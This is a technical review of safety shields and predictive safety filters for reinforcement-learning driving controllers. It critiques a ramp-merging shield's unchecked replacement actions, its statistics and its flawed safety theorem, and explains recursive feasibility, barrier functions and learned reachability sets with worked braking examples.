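Suppose the ego vehicle is on the ramp at 27 metres per second, and a car in the target lane is 14 metres ahead, centre to centre, travelling at 17 metres per second. Both speeds are within Li and colleagues' range of starting speeds. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the ego vehicle will be 13.5 metres further on at step five, half a metre short of where the other car is now, so the move left passes the check. But if both cars are five metres long, there are only nine metres between them, and the gap is closing at 10 metres per second. The MPC can brake at no more than half of $g$, or 4.9 m/s², so it would need 10.2 metres of gap to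 slow to the other car's speed. Once the ego vehicle is in the lane, it will hit the other car unless that car speeds up.

The same test can reject a harmless merge. For example, the ego vehicle may try to pull in behind a faster car that has just passed. The shield blocks this merge if the ego vehicle's forecast position is on road that the other car has already left.

A longer forecast would catch more dangers, but when Li and colleagues moved the check from step five to step ten, the results varied more between training runs, although the policy learned faster. Step five gave the best average cost and reward. None of these settings ensures that the car will still have a safe action at the next decision. Krasowski and colleagues' lane-changing layer handled this by adding full braking to the end of every trajectory and checking the braking as well.

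### Nothing checks the replacement

The shield never tests whether decelerating is safe. It often is, but a car that has just merged may have another close behind it. Braking on the ramp can also make it harder to merge within the test's 70-metre merge zone. If the ego vehicle slows to 12 metres per second beside traffic travelling at 22, it needs about two seconds at the MPC's full acceleration to catch up. A car behind it gains ten metres in that time, so the ego vehicle needs a gap ten metres longer than it did before braking.

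The second MPC run does not catch a bad replacement either, because it only tracks its reference and has no collision constraint. It limits only acceleration, to half of $g$, and steering, to $\pi/8$ radians (22.5 degrees). The steering limit barely restricts the car at highway speed, since it is more than ten times the angle that Polack and colleagues' half-friction rule would allow the example car at 20 metres per second on a dry road.

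Checking the replacement action would take almost no extra computation. In the published algorithm, the second MPC run already forecasts the result of that action, but it returns only the controls and discards the predicted positions. The shield could test those positions for collisions before the car moves. It would then need another option in case the replacement also fails the test.

The ramp-merging planner of Lubars and colleagues had such an option in its own collision-checked plan.

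### An earlier supervisor based on regret

Chen, Jiang and colleagues built an earlier shield with fixed replacements in *Autonomous Driving using Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They put more work into forecasting the other drivers because many of their policy's crashes without the shield happened when another car suddenly changed lanes.

They considered a driver stuck behind a slow car while the ego vehicle approaches in the faster lane. The driver can pull out and risk a collision, or stay and lose time. Their model comes from regret theory, a branch of behavioural economics in which people compare what they would get with what they would have missed. It predicts that the driver pulls out if

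$$w(p)\,q(L) - \big(1-w(p)\big)\,q(1) > 0 .$$

Here $p$ is the driver's estimate of the chance of getting across safely. The model sets it to the time until the ego vehicle arrives divided by 3.5 seconds, capped at 1. $L$ is the penalty for staying behind the slow car, as a multiple of the penalty for a crash. The function $w$ describes how people distort probabilities, and $q$ gives extra weight to large differences in outcome, which represent anticipated regret.

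Suppose a driver is stuck behind a slow car at 5.6 metres per second and wants to do 12.5, while the ego vehicle approaches at 12.5. With the parameters that Chen and colleagues fitted, the model predicts that the driver will pull out if the ego vehicle is at least 17 metres away, or about 2.5 seconds at the closing speed. But $L$ is about 1.2, which means that staying behind the slow car is worse than crashing. This is hard to believe of a real driver. The data came from one person in a driving simulator, where crashes cause no injuries, and the fitted model reproduced only 83.33% of that person's decisions.

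The supervisor projects the other car's path over 0.7 seconds from the predicted decision, and the ego vehicle's path from the proposed action. If the two cars would come within 18 metres of each other, it replaces a lane change with staying in the lane, and speeding up with slowing down. If the action would take the ego vehicle off the road, the supervisor keeps it in its lane. The rules give no replacement for holding speed, which is also dangerous when another car cuts in.

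In 1,500 training runs in the CARLA simulator, the policy crashed 129 times (8.6%) without the supervisor and never with it. That difference is far too large to be chance, but the two other cars started from the same positions in every run and chose their lane changes with the same regret model that the supervisor used to predict them. The experiment therefore shows only that the supervisor works when it correctly predicts the other driver's decision. On the data used to fit that model, the predictions were wrong about one time in six.

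### Choosing a replacement by its forecast

A shield can also forecast every alternative and pick the best. *Deep Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Mixed Traffic* (2021), which describes a system for several automated cars merging together, uses the rule

$$a' = \arg\max_{a \in \mathcal A_{\text{valid}}} \; \min_{1 \le k \le T} d_k(a),$$

where $d_k(a)$ is the distance to the nearest relevant car at forecast step $k$ if the ego vehicle takes action $a$. For each action, the rule finds the tightest moment in the forecast, and it then chooses the action whose tightest moment leaves the most room. Unlike the single test at step five, it looks at every step. It has no minimum distance, though. If every action leads to a collision, the rule still returns one of them, so the system needs a separate test to tell whether the best action is good enough.

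The number of possible action combinations grows quickly with the number of automated cars, and six cars with five actions each have 15,625. The system handles the cars one at a time, so it has to forecast at most 30 actions for six cars. It starts with cars on the ramp, cars near the ramp's end and cars with little room ahead, and each car has to fit around the trajectories already approved for the cars before it. With eight forecast steps of 0.2 seconds, this took about 28 milliseconds in the heaviest traffic. Horizons of eight or nine steps worked best. Shorter ones could leave a car with no safe action a few steps later, and longer ones made the cars too cautious because forecast errors accumulate.

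Liu, Dang and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous Highway Merging in Mixed Traffic Using Reinforcement Learning*, used the same rule for a single automated car, with the same five actions as in Li and colleagues' system. They tested it in 30 episodes at each of three traffic levels and reported no collisions with a forecast of seven or nine steps. With three steps, the car crashed in 0% of episodes in light traffic, 10% in medium traffic and 7% in heavy traffic. Without a shield, the rates were 17%, 0% and 10%. The average speed was higher with seven steps than with nine at every traffic level.

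The result supports forecasting more than three steps ahead, but thirty episodes are too few to show that the controller never crashes. A car that crashes in one episode out of eleven on average would still get through 30 without a crash about 6% of the time.

### Removing or moving an action

Replacing the action is one of three ways to respond to a failed check. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022), a survey and benchmark, defines all three with a safety function $\varphi(s,a)$, which is 1 if the layer has verified action $a$ as safe in state $s$ and 0 otherwise. The function may reject some safe actions but must never accept an unsafe one.

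**Replacement** keeps the policy's action if $\varphi = 1$ and otherwise substitutes another verified action. The substitute can be a random choice from the verified set or the output of a fail-safe controller. The shield of Li and colleagues does not meet this definition because its substitutes are unverified.

**Removal**, usually called action masking, tests the actions first and lets the policy choose only from those that pass. If the policy $\pi$ assigns a probability to each action, the new probabilities are

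$$\pi_m(a \mid s) = \frac{\varphi(s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} \varphi(s,a')\,\pi(a' \mid s)} .$$

Suppose a policy on the ramp gives "left" a probability of 60%, "accelerate" 20%, "idle" 15% and "decelerate" 5%, and the check rejects the first two. If the shield removes the rejected actions and rescales the remaining probabilities, the car idles with probability 75% and decelerates with probability 25%, which keeps the policy's 3-to-1 ratio between those actions. If the shield instead replaces every rejected action with deceleration, the car decelerates with probability 85%, although the policy rated deceleration the less likely of the two permitted actions.

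Removal requires a forecast for every action at every decision, even when the policy's first choice would have been fine. With five actions and two decisions per second, the merging system would need ten forecasts a second instead of two, which is probably feasible because its optimisation problem is small. The layer also needs a fallback for when no action passes, such as the adaptive cruise controller in the Munich lane-changing study.

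Removing actions with fixed rules takes less computation. The multi-vehicle merging system first removes changes into nonexistent lanes and attempts to exceed the speed limits, then checks the remaining actions for collisions. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that most driving studies of this kind use rules that ignore the car's current state. Such rules can prevent nonsensical actions, but they do not account for whether a gap is open.

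**Projection** replaces a continuous action with the nearest verified one. Wang's layer for acceleration and yaw rate did this, and predictive safety filters do too. If the verified accelerations run from −2 to 2 m/s² and the policy outputs 3, the car accelerates at 2. An output of 1 is left unchanged. Projection makes little sense for the five merging actions, because there is no obvious distance between "left" and "decelerate".

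Removing unsafe actions is harder when actions are continuous, because a computer cannot test infinitely many of them one by one. Krasowski and colleagues instead scale the policy's whole range down to fit the verified one. If the full range is −4 to 4 m/s² and the verified range is −2 to 2, a request for 3 becomes 1.5, and a request for 1 becomes 0.5 even though it was already safe. Projection, which replaces an unsafe request with the nearest safe action, leaves safe requests unchanged but turns both 3 and 4 into 2. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this "action aliasing". It matters mainly in training, where both requests receive the same reward.

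In the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues, all three methods prevented every safety violation while a policy learned to balance a pendulum or stabilise a simulated quadrotor. Replacing an action with a random verified one earned the highest average reward across five learning algorithms and intervened least often. This ranking may not carry over to traffic, because the tasks involved no road users and the group could compute a set of safe states for each task in advance.

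### Too few crashes to rank the variants

Li and colleagues tested their merging system on highway-env, a simple traffic simulator. The surrounding cars follow a standard car-following model and can brake for the ego vehicle. Every policy was trained in medium traffic and tested for 400 episodes at each of three traffic densities. An episode counts as a success if the ego vehicle reaches its goal with a total cost below 0.5.

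Each variant adds to the previous one. The simplest learns from rewards alone. The second also learns to keep its expected cost below a limit, as in a constrained Markov decision process. The third adds the shield, and the full method also uses several steps of reward at once to estimate how good an action is. The table gives results for high / medium / low traffic density.

| Variant | Collision rate | Average cost | Success (%) | Time to merge (s) |
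|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards alone | 0.010 / 0.008 / 0.005 | 0.44 / 0.25 / 0.10 | 94.5 / 97.5 / 99.2 | 11.59 / 11.33 / 10.82 |
| With cost limit | 0.003 / 0.005 / 0.005 | 0.23 / 0.13 / 0.04 | 97.2 / 97.3 / 99.3 | 12.08 / 11.54 / 10.99 |
| With cost limit and shield | 0.010 / 0.008 / 0.003 | 0.02 / 0.02 / 0.02 | 98.3 / 98.8 / 98.9 | 12.33 / 11.58 / 11.02 |
| Full method | 0.003 / 0.005 / 0.005 | 0.02 / 0.02 / 0.02 | 99.0 / 99.5 / 99.3 | 11.87 / 11.46 / 10.96 |

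In dense traffic, the measured collision rate was 0.003 without the shield and 0.010 with it, but over 400 episodes that is one crash against four, too few to show that the shield raises the rate. Over all three densities, the version with a cost limit crashed five times in 1,200 episodes without the shield and eight times in 1,200 with it. If it were equally safe with and without the shield, 13 crashes would split at least that unevenly 58% of the time. If the true rates were 5 and 8 in 1,200, a test would need about 13,500 episodes with the shield and the same number without it to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference.

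The data therefore do not show that the shield made the car more dangerous or that it prevented crashes. The full method crashed five times, as often as the version without a shield. Li and colleagues say that their method always yields fewer collisions than the baselines, but their table contains several ties. They did not test the multi-step estimates without the shield, so the drop from eight crashes to five does not show what the shield contributes to the full method.

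One difference is large enough that it is unlikely to be chance. A conventional planner, which samples many candidate trajectories and picks the best, crashed about 20 times in the same number of episodes. It merged faster, though, taking 10.44 seconds against 11.87 in the high-density test.

To set the traffic density, Li and colleagues make the initial gap between cars a fixed distance plus a factor times the speed of the car behind. The factor is 0.5 to 0.7 for "low" density and 0.8 to 1 for "high" density, so as printed, high-density traffic has larger gaps. Either the formula or the labels are probably reversed. The range for "medium" density, 0.5 to 1, includes both of the other ranges.

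### What the cost measures

The clearest result in the table is the fall in average cost, from as much as 0.23 to 0.02. The cost has three parts:

- collisions
- risky behaviour, which means a forecast collision, a forecast failure to merge before the ramp ends, or a target lane that another car is blocking
- unexpected decisions, such as turning right after merging.

A car blocks the lane if it is within five metres of the ego vehicle along the road and their speeds differ by no more than 1.5 metres per second.

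Crashes account for little of the original average cost of 0.23. If a crash adds one point to the cost, four crashes in 400 episodes add 0.01 to the average. Most of the rest must have come from risky behaviour and unexpected decisions, which the shield's rules target. For example, when the policy selects a right turn after merging, the shield makes the car idle instead, and the algorithm computes the cost from the idling. The fall in cost is therefore good evidence that the shield enforces its rules, but weak evidence that the rules make driving safer. The same limit applies to the improved success rates, because success requires a low cost.

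Reducing such behaviour can still be useful. In one illustrated run, the policy without the shield turned right seven seconds into the episode, after it had merged, and the shield would have prevented that. But low cost did not guarantee few crashes in the test. A policy trained with PPO, with neither a shield nor a cost limit, had average costs of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.01, about the same as the full method. It crashed about 11 times in 1,200 episodes, more than any of the four versions in the table.

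This matters for the "human-aligned" part of the system, which lets users choose how much risk they accept. It uses fuzzy logic, a method for calculating with vague categories such as "conservative" and "aggressive", to convert the user's risk preference and the traffic density into a cost limit between 0 and 0.1. For example, a preference of 45% and a density of 0.57 give a limit of 0.0595. Someone who chooses a higher limit is mostly accepting more driving alongside other cars and more odd decisions, not a known increase in the chance of a crash. A higher limit may also bring little benefit. When Li and colleagues varied the limit from 0.001 to 0.1, the average reward hardly changed, and both reward and cost were best at 0.01.

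### The safety theorem

Li and colleagues also offer a proof that the shield improves safety. Let $Q_c(s,a)$ be the expected total of current and future costs from taking action $a$ in state $s$. According to their theorem, if the shield replaces an unsafe action $a$ with $\tilde a$, then $Q_c(s,\tilde a) < Q_c(s,a)$.

The proof splits the difference into an immediate part and a future part:

$$Q_c(s,a) - Q_c(s,\tilde a) = \underbrace{c(s,a) - c(s,\tilde a)}_{\text{cost now}} + \gamma\,\underbrace{\big[V_c(s') - V_c(\tilde s')\big]}_{\text{cost later}} ,$$

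where $V_c$ is the expected cost from a state onwards, and $s'$ and $\tilde s'$ are the states that follow the two actions. (The paper omits the discount factor $\gamma$ here, which does not affect the argument.) If both parts are positive, the theorem follows at once.

But the proof assumes that both parts are positive. It assumes that the original action has a higher cost now. It also assumes that the shield will keep replacing unsafe actions, and concludes from this that every later step will have a lower cost too. The proof needed to show that braking now leads to a better situation than the original action, but it assumes this instead.

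The assumption can easily fail near the end of the ramp. Suppose a proposed move left has a cost of 0.2 because it passes close to another car, but it completes the merge and has no later cost. The shield replaces it with decelerating, which has no immediate cost but leaves a 30% chance that the car will fail to merge, at a cost of 1. Without discounting, the replacement raises the expected total cost from 0.2 to 0.3.

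Even a correct version of this theorem would show only that the replacement has a lower expected cost, and would not rule out a collision. A guarantee against collisions needs recursive feasibility. In the terms of Krasowski and colleagues, the safety function may accept an action only if every state that action could lead to is safe and has at least one further action the function would accept. The model must also cover everything the other cars may do. The merging shield assumes constant speeds and checks only one moment, so it meets neither condition.

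### Remedies that Li and colleagues propose

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their system still has collisions. They consider a direct comparison with the multi-vehicle system unfair because that system coordinates several automated cars and has a longer merge zone of 100 metres, and they note that it reached zero collisions only with well-tuned settings. To reduce their own collision rate, they suggest tuning the cost terms, the cost limit and the forecast step automatically, or training the policy to avoid the worst outcomes rather than a high average cost.

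Both might help, but with only one to four crashes per 400 episodes, it would take far larger tests to find out. Without larger tests, a tuning program that picks the settings with the fewest crashes would mostly pick settings that had few crashes by chance.

They also suggest adding collision constraints to the MPC that drives the car, which would require more computation. The constraints would fix a more basic fault, but the car would then need a fallback for when the MPC finds no plan that satisfies them.

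For later work, they propose a vehicle model that includes tyre forces for high speeds, tests on real driving data, and methods that account for uncertain observations and other drivers' reactions. They do not propose checking the replacement action.

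## Predictive safety filters and the proof that they keep a car safe

The merging shield never checks its replacement actions, so it can swap one dangerous action for another. A predictive safety filter avoids this by allowing an action only if it can find a backup plan, a sequence of controls that starts with that action and is predicted to bring the car to a safe state. If the filter finds no new plan at the next step, the car can still follow the old one. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, developed this filter for learned controllers in general and proved that it keeps a system within its constraints. The proof holds for any policy, including one that is untrained or badly trained or, as they suggest, a student driver.

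### The filter problem

At time step $k$ the car is in state $x(k)$ and the policy proposes the action $u_{\text{RL}}$. The filter then solves

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \; \|u_0 - u_{\text{RL}}\|$$

subject to

$$\begin{aligned}
x_0 &= x(k), \\
x_{i+1} &= f(x_i,u_i), && 0 \le i < N, \\
x_i &\in \mathcal X, \quad u_i \in \mathcal U, && 0 \le i < N, \\
x_N &\in \mathcal S.
\end{aligned}$$

The set $\mathcal X$ contains the permitted states, such as those in which the car is on the road and clear of obstacles. The set $\mathcal U$ contains the controls that the steering and brakes can deliver. The terminal safe set $\mathcal S$ could contain, for example, every state in which the car is stopped in a permitted place. The simple controller that keeps the car safe there would then hold the brake.

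The constraints are those of ordinary MPC, but the objective measures only the distance between the first control and $u_{\text{RL}}$, with no terms for speed, comfort or progress. The rest of the plan can be slow or uncomfortable, because its only purpose is to show that the car can still reach $\mathcal S$. If some permitted plan begins with $u_{\text{RL}}$, the minimum is zero and the filter passes the action unchanged. Otherwise the filter returns the closest action that does begin a permitted plan.

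Wabersich and Zeilinger add one more constraint, which keeps the plan in the region where the model is accurate. A filter for a car could use it to exclude speeds and steering angles that no test drive has covered.

The filter's optimization problem is a quadratic program when the model is linear and the constraint sets are flat-sided, and standard solvers handle it quickly. A nonlinear vehicle model makes the problem nonconvex, as Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) note in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, and a solver can then fail to find a plan even when one exists.

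### Keeping the last plan

The complete algorithm has three cases. At every time step, the filter does the following:

1. It solves the problem with the full horizon $N$. If it finds a plan, it records the time and the car carries out the first control.
2. If it finds none, it shortens the horizon by one step for every step since the last success and solves the problem again. The car carries out the first control of the shorter plan.
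3. If the horizon has shrunk to zero, the car has arrived in $\mathcal S$, and the simple controller takes over.

The filter tries the full horizon again at every step, so the policy regains its influence as soon as a new plan exists.

Suppose the horizon is eight steps and the last full plan was computed at step 20. By step 21 the car has carried out the plan's first control, and the other seven still lead to $\mathcal S$. The shortened problem therefore has at least one solution, the rest of the old plan. Solving it is still worthwhile, because there may be another seven-step plan whose first control is closer to the one the policy now proposes. If the solver fails or runs out of time, the car can carry out the remaining controls from the old plan.

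### Why a plan always exists

The proof of recursive feasibility is short, but it needs all of these assumptions:

1. A permitted plan exists at the first step.
2. The filter receives the car's true state.
3. The car carries out the chosen control exactly, and its next state is exactly the one that $f$ predicts.
4. The constraints do not change, so a plan that is permitted now will still be permitted at the next step.
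5. Every state in $\mathcal S$ satisfies the constraints, and the simple controller $\kappa$ keeps the car in $\mathcal S$ using only permitted controls.
6. The filter has a permitted plan ready at every step, either from the solver or from memory.

Now suppose that at some step the filter has a plan $u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}$ with forecast states $x_0,\dots,x_N$.

- The car carries out $u_0$. Because the model is exact, it arrives in $x_1$.
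- Take the controls that are left, $u_1,\dots,u_{N-1}$, and add $\kappa(x_N)$ at the end. This is again a sequence of $N$ permitted controls.
- It leads the car from $x_1$ through $x_2,\dots,x_N$. These states satisfied the constraints in the old plan, and the constraints have not changed.
- The old plan ended in $\mathcal S$ and $\kappa$ keeps the car there, so the new final state is in $\mathcal S$ too.

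The new sequence is therefore a permitted plan of full length. Since a permitted plan exists at the first step, one exists at the second, and so on for as long as the car drives. A permitted plan must satisfy the constraints from its first state, which is the car's actual state, so the car never violates them.

Wabersich and Zeilinger make a weaker assumption than the fifth one. Their simple controller must keep the system within the constraints forever, but the system may leave $\mathcal S$. If $\kappa(x_N)$ is added, the plan might then end outside $\mathcal S$. Only a plan of length $N-1$ is certain to exist, so their algorithm shortens the horizon.

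Their test, a simulated pendulum that learns to swing up without overshooting, shows why the weaker condition is useful. The safe set consists of angles within 30 degrees of hanging straight down and speeds of at most 30 degrees per second, and the simple controller applies no torque. A pendulum at the edge of that set can leave it by swinging out to about 31 degrees, but it stays well within the limits of −60 and 185 degrees. The policy learned the swing-up in eight attempts, or about 30 seconds, without breaking a limit.

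The fourth assumption is especially hard to meet on a road. Other cars move, so the constraints have to cover every position that the traffic forecast allows, and sensors keep detecting things that were not in the last plan. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) points out that when a filter relies on what a robot currently perceives, a plan that is safe now can become unsafe once that information is updated. The second and third assumptions never hold exactly either, and the usual remedy is to tighten the constraints.

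### Braking for an obstacle

As an example, suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s and a stationary obstacle is 50 metres ahead of its bumper. The car can brake at up to 6 m/s², each time step lasts 0.5 seconds, and the learned policy always requests an acceleration of 2 m/s². The terminal safe set contains every state in which the car is stopped before the obstacle.

If the car accelerates for one step, it covers $20 \cdot 0.5 + \tfrac12 \cdot 2 \cdot 0.5^2 = 10.25$ metres and reaches 21 metres per second. An emergency stop from there takes $21^2/(2\cdot 6) = 36.75$ metres. The total is 47 metres, so a backup plan exists and the filter lets the request through.

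At the next step the obstacle is 39.75 metres away. Accelerating again would take the car 10.75 metres further and up to 22 metres per second, from where it needs another 40.3 metres to stop. No backup plan can begin with this action. The filter looks for the acceleration $a$ closest to 2 that leaves just enough room:

$$\underbrace{21\cdot 0.5 + \tfrac12 a \cdot 0.5^2}_{\text{this step}} + \underbrace{\frac{(21+0.5a)^2}{12}}_{\text{emergency stop}} = 39.75 .$$

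The solution is $a \approx -4.2$, so the car brakes at 4.2 m/s². From then on it has no room to spare, and the filter permits only full braking.

| Time (s) | Distance left (m) | Speed (m/s) | Distance needed if the car accelerates (m) | Acceleration applied (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 20.0 | 47.0 | +2 |
| 0.5 | 39.8 | 21.0 | 51.1 | −4.2 |
| 1.0 | 29.8 | 18.9 | 42.7 | −6 |
| 1.5 | 21.1 | 15.9 | 32.0 | −6 |

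The car comes to rest at the obstacle after about 4.2 seconds. A real filter would set the limit a few metres before the obstacle. The car brakes late and hard because the objective leaves the policy's actions unchanged for as long as a stop remains possible.

By contrast, a check that looks only one second ahead and has no condition on the final state passes the second request, made at 0.5 seconds, because accelerating for a full second would move the car 22 metres and the obstacle is 39.75 metres away. Half a second later, the car is travelling at 22 metres per second and needs 40.3 metres to stop, but only 29 remain. A crash is now unavoidable, yet the check passes the third request as well. It first raises an alarm when the obstacle is 17.75 metres away. Even with full braking from there, the car hits the obstacle at about 17.8 metres per second (64 km/h).

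### Standstill and larger safe sets

Requiring the plan to end at a standstill makes $\mathcal S$ easy to define, but the horizon then has to be long enough for the car to stop. In the example, the first plan has the car accelerate for one step and brake for seven, so it needs a horizon of eight steps, or four seconds. With seven steps, the filter would brake at 4 m/s² immediately, even on an empty road, because the car could not otherwise stop within the horizon. With six steps, the filter would find no plan.

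*Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) also ends its backup plans in a safe stationary state. Its filter tests random control sequences instead of running an optimiser, and its proof by induction starts from a first step at which the filter passes the policy's action unchanged. *Reachability-Guided Sequential Quadratic Programming-Guarded Model Predictive Path Integral* (2026) warns that sampling-based controllers generally have no guarantee of recursive feasibility, because they may fail to sample a feasible plan even when one exists. Storing the last plan removes this problem, as long as the other assumptions hold.

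When the backup is a fixed rule such as full braking, the filter can simulate the proposed action followed by the rule instead of searching for a plan. If the simulated trajectory is unsafe, the filter applies the rule. Schoellig and colleagues call this model predictive shielding. It takes little computation but is cruder than searching for a plan. At the second step of the example, it would brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4.2, and it would reject any action that is safe only because the car can steer around the obstacle.

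A larger terminal set allows a shorter horizon. Let $d$ be the distance to the obstacle and $v$ the speed, and let $\mathcal S$ contain every state with $d \ge v^2/12$. Full braking from any of these states stops the car in time and keeps it in the set, because the distance left and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount. With this set, the filter needs a horizon of only one step, and its decisions are the same as in the table. This is the largest set that works, because a car outside it will hit the obstacle whatever it does.

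### Barrier functions

The same set can be written with a function that measures how far the car is from its edge:

$$b(x) = d - \frac{v^2}{12} .$$

This is the distance that would be left after an emergency stop, and the car is in the safe set as long as $b \ge 0$. A control barrier function, as in Wang's layer for steering and acceleration, limits how fast such a margin may shrink. In discrete time, the condition on the control $u$ can take the form

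$$b\big(f(x,u)\big) \ge (1-\alpha)\, b(x), \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1 .$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the margin only has to stay at or above zero, and the car behaves as in the table. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the car may lose at most half its margin in one step. The margin starts at 16.7 metres, and accelerating would reduce it to 3, so the filter now rejects even the first request. The car instead brakes at 0.9 m/s² in the first step, 3.3 in the second and 4.5 in the third. A smaller $\alpha$ makes the car brake earlier and more smoothly, but the filter overrules the policy more often.

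A barrier function is valid only if, in every state of the safe set, some permitted control satisfies the condition. Suppose an engineer uses the distance alone, $b = d$, with $\alpha = 0.5$. The filter allows the first three requests for acceleration. By then the car is 17.75 metres from the obstacle at 23 metres per second, and satisfying the condition would require braking at 21 m/s². The filter has no solution, and the car crashes as it did with the one-second check.

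In the braking example, a valid function is easy to find because stopping distance has a formula. For nonlinear systems, finding one is generally difficult, as Schoellig and colleagues explain, and the functions engineers find usually cover only part of the largest safe set. A predictive filter can work with a small terminal set because it plans several steps ahead to reach it. This planning takes more computing time in the car than the barrier filter needs, since the barrier filter solves only a small one-step problem.

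### A safe set for a racing car

Tearle and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested a predictive safety filter on a 1:28 scale remote-controlled car. They describe it as the first experiment with such a filter on a complex and highly dynamic system. At 80 steps a second, the filter's 60-step forecast covers 0.75 seconds. *Chronos and CRS* (Carron, Bodmer and colleagues, 2022) describes a later ETH car, built on the same chassis, that reached about 2.5 metres per second on a track. At that speed, a car travels about 1.9 metres in 0.75 seconds.

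A filter that had to find a complete stop within that distance would probably get in the way of fast driving. Tearle and colleagues therefore chose a safe set of moving states, in which the car drives close to the centre line at a steady speed. They describe the car relative to the track by its sideways offset, heading error, forward speed, sideways speed and yaw rate. For a bend of constant curvature, there is one combination of these values, together with a steering angle and motor command, that the car can hold indefinitely. Let $\bar x$ be the deviation from that combination. The safe set is an ellipsoid around it,

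$$\mathcal S = \{\bar x : \bar x^\top P \bar x \le 1\},$$

and the simple controller corrects the steering and motor commands by $K\bar x$. If the linearised car moves according to $\bar x_{k+1} = (A+BK)\,\bar x_k$, the matrices $P$ and $K$ have to satisfy

$$(A+BK)^\top P\,(A+BK) - P \preceq -Q ,$$

where $Q$ is positive definite. In words, the quantity $\bar x^\top P \bar x$ must become smaller at every step. If it is at most 1 now, it will be at most 1 at the next step, so the car stays in the ellipsoid.

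An optimisation program found the largest ellipsoid for which a single $P$ and $K$ work at 21 different curvatures, from the tightest left bend to the tightest right bend. This shows only that the linearised car stays inside the ellipsoid at those 21 curvatures. Tearle and colleagues therefore ran a second program that searched the ellipsoid for a state and a curvature from which the nonlinear model would leave it. They started the search from 1,000 random points and found no such case. This is good evidence, but the search problem is nonconvex, so a local search can miss a violation between its starting points.

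In one experiment, a person drove with a joystick, at first normally and then deliberately badly, failing to turn into corners and swerving towards the wall. The filter barely changed the normal driving and kept the car on the track during the bad driving. In the other experiment, a small neural network learned to imitate a racing MPC. The network drove, the MPC supplied the action it would have taken in each state the car had visited, and the network trained on the enlarged dataset. In the first round, the filter repeatedly intervened when the network started to cut corners. A few rounds later, the filter hardly intervened. Tearle and colleagues show the paths of these runs but don't count the laps or interventions, so the experiments show that the filter can work on hardware but not how often it would fail.

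### Where the racing filter departs from the proof

The car's behaviour does not follow from the proof, because the implementation breaks several of its conditions.

The track limits and the terminal condition are soft constraints, so the solver can always return a plan, but that plan may leave the track or end outside the safe set. If the penalties are exact, the solver returns such a plan only when no permitted plan exists. However, Schoellig and colleagues state this property for convex problems, and this problem is not convex. Carron and colleagues, whose open-source software includes the filter, write that it "guarantees safety" by planning towards known safe states. This guarantee holds for the problem with hard constraints, but not for the version that Tearle and colleagues ran on the car.

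The safe set is also valid only while the curvature stays constant. Where a straight meets a bend, the steady state jumps, and the ellipsoid moves with it. A plan that ended in the ellipsoid for the straight may end outside the one for the bend, and the step of the proof that extends the old plan then fails. Tearle and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the set is conservative enough for the controller to handle the jump in practice. They choose the curvature for the terminal set by a rule of thumb, taking it at a distance ahead that depends on the motor command.

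To keep up with 80 decisions a second, the solver runs only one iteration per step, starting from the previous solution, rather than iterating until it converges. The plan may therefore satisfy the model and the constraints only approximately. The objective also includes a small penalty on abrupt changes, which prevents the controls from flickering at the edge of the track but can cause the filter to slightly alter an action that was already safe.

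Many controllers drop the terminal condition. *Policy Library CBF* reports that practitioners often do this where a terminal set is hard to construct while the robot is moving, because MPC works very well without one. A long horizon can make up for a missing terminal set in most situations. In the braking example, the one-second check fails because it is too short, and a five-second check that includes braking would have accepted and rejected the same requests as the filter. But without a terminal set, nobody can say in advance how long the horizon must be to cover every situation the car will meet.

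### Learning the safe set of a full-size car

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is a method for computing the largest safe set directly. It starts from a margin $\ell(x)$, such as the distance to the road edge, which is negative once the car has left the road. It then computes the smallest margin that the car will experience if it drives as well as possible from $x$ onwards. Leaving out disturbances, the calculation starts with $V = \ell$ and repeats the update

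$$V(x) \leftarrow \min\Big\{\ell(x),\; \max_{u \in \mathcal U} V\big(f(x,u)\big)\Big\}$$

until $V$ stops changing. The safe set consists of all states with $V(x) \ge 0$, and $V$ can serve as a barrier function.

The update has to run on a grid of states. With 100 values for each state variable, the braking example, which has two variables, needs 10,000 grid points, while a car model with eight needs $10^{16}$. Researchers therefore train a neural network to approximate $V$ from a sample of states. But most states are clearly safe or unsafe and provide little information about where the edge of the safe set lies.

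In *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026), Dallas, Lew and colleagues from the Toyota Research Institute and Stanford generate training states near that edge. In the braking example, the edge is a single trajectory, the emergency stop that ends exactly at the obstacle. Starting at the obstacle with zero speed and running full braking backwards in time traces this trajectory. The group does the same for a car on a track. A trajectory that only just stays on the road touches the road edge while moving parallel to it. The group follows such a trajectory backwards from the point of contact, using the controls determined by Pontryagin's maximum principle, a set of conditions that optimal trajectories must satisfy.

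The tests used an oval with 20-metre straights and bends of 12-metre radius. Three fifths of the training states came from near the boundary, chosen either by the new method or uniformly. Each figure is an average over four networks.

| Network and training | Failure rate, uniform sampling | Failure rate, boundary trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers, 30,000 rounds | 66% | 30% |
| Three layers, 30,000 rounds | 50% | 45% |
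| Three layers, 70,000 rounds, 4.5 s horizon | 35% | 16% |
| Three layers, 70,000 rounds, 6 s horizon | 47% | 36% |

The new method helps most when the network is small or the training short. Longer training narrows its advantage over uniform sampling and brought the failure rate down to about 8%, which is still far from a guarantee of safety. Uniform sampling also produced a safe set that was too optimistic, which is a dangerous kind of error. The car's true safe set takes too much computation to find, so Dallas and colleagues measured the accuracy of their sets against one from a larger network with more training. The best overlap was 75%, so a quarter of the states in at least one of the two sets were missing from the other.

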